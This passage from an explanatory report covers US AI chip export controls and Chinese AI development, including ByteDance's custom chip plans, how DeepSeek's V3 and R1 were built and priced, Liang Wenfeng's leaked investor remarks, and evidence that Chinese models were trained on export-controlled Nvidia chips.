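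These limits applied to ByteDance's chip even if a Taiwanese factory made it. According to Berkeley Lab's summary of the 2022 rule, the controls also cover chips made abroad if the factory, or a major part of it, is itself a product of certain US technology. TSMC depends on American equipment, so it could make the chip without a licence only if the design stayed below the thresholds. TSMC offered modern manufacturing, which Chinese factories struggled to match because the same controls limited the equipment they could buy. Broadcom offered design experience and, as an American company, had a strong incentive to keep the design within the rules.

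The limits would have constrained the chip severely. A 5-nanometre process fits a lot of performance into a small area, so a chip scoring 2,300 would have to be larger than 719 square millimetres to keep its performance density below 3.2, and chips that large are expensive to make. It would be simpler to keep the score below 1,600, where no density limit applies, but the chip would then have about a tenth of the H100's processing power. Large numbers of such chips could still be useful for running Doubao or recommending videos, but they would be a poor substitute for the H100 in training. Neither Reuters nor Huang gave the planned chip's speed, so ByteDance's choice is unknown.

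It is also unclear what became of the chip. Two years later ByteDance was still looking for designers. Qualcomm, another American company, was in talks to design custom AI chips for it (Constantin, 2026, *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance*). Qualcomm was also helping it secure factory capacity for a general-purpose processor due in early 2027 (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*). In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks to buy custom data-centre chips from Taiwan's MediaTek (cited in TechNode, 2026, *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers*). Large companies often use several chip suppliers, so the search does not prove that the Broadcom project failed. But if the chip did go into production, it did not meet all of ByteDance's needs.

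## DeepSeek and the argument over chip controls, December 2024 to December 2026

DeepSeek, whose V2 model had set off the price cuts of 2024, released a bigger model called V3 on 26 December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025. It published the weights of both. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost less than $6 million. By then the US had been restricting the sale of AI chips to China for more than two years, and people arguing over whether the controls worked immediately cited DeepSeek as evidence.

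Huang's colleagues at Bloomberg covered DeepSeek, but no story about the company under Huang's own byline has been found. *What is China’s DeepSeek* (Rai and Purnell, 2025) explained the company on 27 January. Saritha Rai also discussed its founder, Liang Wenfeng, on a Bloomberg podcast, and NDTV published the transcript in May as *Who Is The Mysterious Founder Of China's DeepSeek* (2025). Haze Fan and Pei Li reported on DeepSeek's fundraising in 2026.

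### How V3 saved computation

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for any one token. It does this with a design called a mixture of experts. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and in most of V3's layers DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 256 small ones, called experts, plus one more that every token uses. A component called a router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight that score highest.

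The amount of computation depends on the parameters in use, so V3 needs roughly one-eighteenth as much as an ordinary model of the same size. It needs just as much memory, because the chips must hold all 671 billion parameters in case the router selects any of them.

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800. Its engineers wrote software that moved data between chips while the chips were calculating, which made the H800's slow links less of a handicap. They also did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

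### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's V3 paper breaks the training run into three stages and prices them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

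The hours are believable. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which for V3 gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over the main stage's hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 17% of the H800's top speed on 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek had 2,048 of these chips, so the main stage would have taken 54 days.

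But the figure covers one successful run. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek states in the paper, along with salaries, data and the cost of serving users. It also doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, suggests that a final run may use a fifth or less of a project's total compute. On that basis, V3's computing would have cost at least $28 million.

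On the podcast, Rai mentioned outside estimates of a billion dollars or more. Those estimates are compatible with the $5.6 million figure, since building a company that can train such a model costs far more than training it once. Comparing the $5.6 million with another company's whole budget makes DeepSeek look much more efficient than it was.

### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, first making an experimental version, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model wrote several answers to each maths or coding problem, and a simple program checked whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests. The model also earned a reward for setting out its reasoning in a marked section before the answer.

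DeepSeek scored each answer against its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards varied. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, four of them right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

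DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples of reasoning at this stage, but the model began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, against 79.2% for o1. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of this extra training at $294,000, again at $2 an hour.

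### The market fall and Tencent's change of mind

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion of market value, which Rai and Purnell described as a stock market record. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 3%, according to *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025). Investors had bet that better AI would always need more of the most advanced chips, and DeepSeek seemed to have shown otherwise.

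The V3 paper, including the cost figure, had been public for a month by then. The new developments were R1's release and the rise of DeepSeek's app to the top of the iPhone charts in the US and several other countries. The fall shows how suddenly investors changed their minds, but it's poor evidence that AI would need fewer chips. Cheaper models can also attract more users, and serving them takes chips. DeepSeek later raised billions of dollars, partly to buy more computing capacity.

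Chinese companies' response was better evidence of the model's quality. In February Tencent let selected users of its Yuanbao chatbot choose between DeepSeek and its own reasoning model, and began testing DeepSeek in WeChat, which had over a billion monthly users, Fortune reported. Baidu said it would add DeepSeek to its search engine. Both companies had spent years on their own models and had reason to prefer them. R1's open weights made the decision easier, because a company could run the model on its own chips without paying DeepSeek.

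### Two readings of the chip controls

One reading was that the controls had failed. Rai and Purnell wrote that DeepSeek's progress suggested Chinese engineers had got around the restrictions by using limited resources more efficiently. Bloomberg Businessweek promoted its June 2025 cover story, *The "Tech Madman" founder threatening US dominance in the AI race*, with the claim that China's AI industry was "thriving despite US efforts to slow it down". Rai went further on the podcast and called necessity the mother of innovation, which would mean the controls had helped Chinese innovation.

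The other reading was that the controls had barely begun to matter when DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had collected 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, before any ban, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund rout*. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. On this view, DeepSeek succeeded with chips the rules did not yet cover, and a shortage of compute would hold it back later.

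Nobody outside DeepSeek knew how many chips it had. Bloomberg cited the analyst Dylan Patel, who speculated that the company needed at least 50,000 H100s. The US had required a licence for the H100 since 2022, so if he was right, DeepSeek's legal purchases did not account for all its chips.

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote to the US commerce secretary about Nvidia's part in R1. He cited records showing that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support to get more out of its H800s, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). The letter weakens the claim that DeepSeek became efficient only because chips were scarce, since Nvidia had also helped. But Nvidia had been free to sell the H800, so its help with the chip is not evidence of smuggling.

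The two readings also depend on different standards of success. The controls had failed by January 2025 if their purpose was to prevent China from building strong models at all. If the purpose was to leave Chinese companies with less compute than their American rivals, success depends on how much compute those companies had and what they could have done with more. The best evidence on that came from DeepSeek's founder.

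### What Liang told investors

In July 2026, a transcript of a nearly four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread online in China. DeepSeek did not confirm that it was genuine, according to Feng (2026) in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. Fan and Li (2026) noted in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified it. But institutions that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed to China's National Business Daily that the contents were accurate and that the meeting took place in May, as Li and Wen (2026) reported in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*.

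The meeting more likely took place in May. Cunningham connects it with a funding round in July, but Fan and Li place Liang's comments in DeepSeek's first round, which closed in June and raised $7 billion. They also report that DeepSeek suspended its second round partly because the leak had frustrated Liang.

Liang attributed every difference between Chinese and American AI, including the difference in talent, to computing resources. He said 50 billion yuan, about all the money DeepSeek was raising, would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. By his estimate, the biggest model in the world used about 800 billion parameters per token, while the biggest Chinese models used tens of billions. Training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting any used for research. American companies don't publish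 these figures, so the 800 billion is a well-informed guess.

DeepSeek had far less than that. ifeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript, puts its compute at the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. Huawei had also allocated it about 16,000 Ascend chips, or 8% of the 200,000 Liang said he would need. Cunningham finds Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one GB300 reasonable for inference but estimates that training needs eight to ten, so even 200,000 might be too few.

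These remarks strongly support the second reading, although Liang was asking investors for money to buy chips and had a reason to stress the shortage. But he had already told an interviewer in 2024, well before DeepSeek sought outside investment, that chip bans were the company's main problem.

Liang also said that bigger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He presumably meant Nvidia chips that the US rules barred, but he gave no number or supplier. DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. If the transcript is accurate, barred chips were getting past the controls and DeepSeek was still short of compute, so the remark doesn't neatly support either reading.

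The shortage also affected how DeepSeek designed its models. Liang said that lower running costs let the company train and serve bigger models on the same chips. He set prices to recover hardware costs in ten months, and believed that outside companies running the same open-weight models could not match his costs. DeepSeek chose to keep prices low even though Liang said that raising them by half would hardly reduce use.

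### How the chips kept coming

US policy on chip exports changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to sell even Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would grant those licences. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory.

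ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s by August 2026, according to DIGITIMES. That was enough to repeat V3's whole training run in under 12 days, assuming the chips ran at the H800's speed. Each company's H200s provided perhaps half the compute that Liang said DeepSeek had in May, and far less than the 50,000 newer and faster GB300s that he thought a model of the largest size would need.

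Chinese developers also seem to have used Nvidia's newest chip generation, Blackwell, which the US did not allow Nvidia to export to China. In November 2026 Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* presented evidence from published weights. A model's weights start out as random numbers that depend partly on the hardware that generates them. The researchers recovered traces of these starting values and searched for hardware settings that reproduced them. Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, including DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation.

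This is better evidence than an anonymous tip, since anyone with the weights and the right chips can check it. It shows which kind of chip created the starting values, and it would be odd, though possible, to do the rest of the training on another kind. It doesn't show where the chips were. A company could have smuggled them into China, or it could have rented them in Malaysia, which US rules still allowed when these models came out.

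The US Commerce Department issued a rule on such remote access in November 2026. Jing Yang of The Information discussed it with Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, and thought remote access would very likely be curbed. By then DeepSeek and Moonshot had more money than compute to spend it on, and investors were offering chips as well as cash. Companies tied to Alice Huang, a central figure in allegations about Nvidia chips reaching China, had invested in DeepSeek and promised it Nvidia chips, according to The Information's *Alice Huang’s Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips*. The promise doesn't show that the chips were delivered, but it suggests DeepSeek was short of them.

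Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much Chinese developers could do under these conditions. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token. Cunningham estimates that its main training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly seven times as many as V3's. He assumes 35 trillion tokens of training data, the figure for another Chinese model, because Moonshot hasn't published its own. Moonshot had evidently found much more compute than DeepSeek used in 2024. But Liang estimates that the largest American model used nearly eight times as many parameters per token as K3.

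Chinese chips could do part of this work. Meituan, the food-delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, and Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible. But LongCat performs well below the leading models. A training run the size of K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s and around five days on the same number of GB300s. Two people told The Information, for its article *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, that DeepSeek wanted to train more of its models on Chinese chips and that Liang expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026.

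### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

Another explanation for DeepSeek's success is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek openly used this common technique to train small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The dispute is over whether it also trained on the outputs of American models without permission. In April 2025 a House committee concluded that DeepSeek had unlawfully taken data from OpenAI. The Chinese embassy called the claims groundless, and DeepSeek did not comment on the report, according to NDTV.

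In the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text deliberately. Training on those pages would be an indirect and much weaker form of distillation. It can't explain R1-Zero's gains during reinforcement learning, because the rewards came from checking answers and there was no stronger model to imitate.

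If large-scale copying contributed to later models, Chinese successes would be weaker evidence of how well a company can do without chips, because American companies would have paid for some of the computing. Chip controls also don't stop companies abroad from obtaining a model's answers.

### The gap at the end of 2026

By December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best public American ones, and the leading American labs also had stronger unreleased models. In May Liang had put the gap at 12 to 18 months and said China was trying to catch up using a twentieth of the compute, according to ifeng Tech. The two estimates may not conflict, since he could have been allowing for unreleased models. He also thought Chinese models might be good enough to replace foreign ones for most purposes within the year.

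Chinese companies lagged by months with a twentieth of the compute, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of either reading. Under the controls, they still built models that businesses around the world wanted to use, but they paid more for compute, waited longer for it and trained smaller models than they would have liked. Cunningham similarly concludes that the controls increasingly affect how Chinese developers build their models rather than whether they can. It is still unknown how much stronger those models would have been with unlimited Nvidia chips, and the controls should have stopped some of the chips used to build them.
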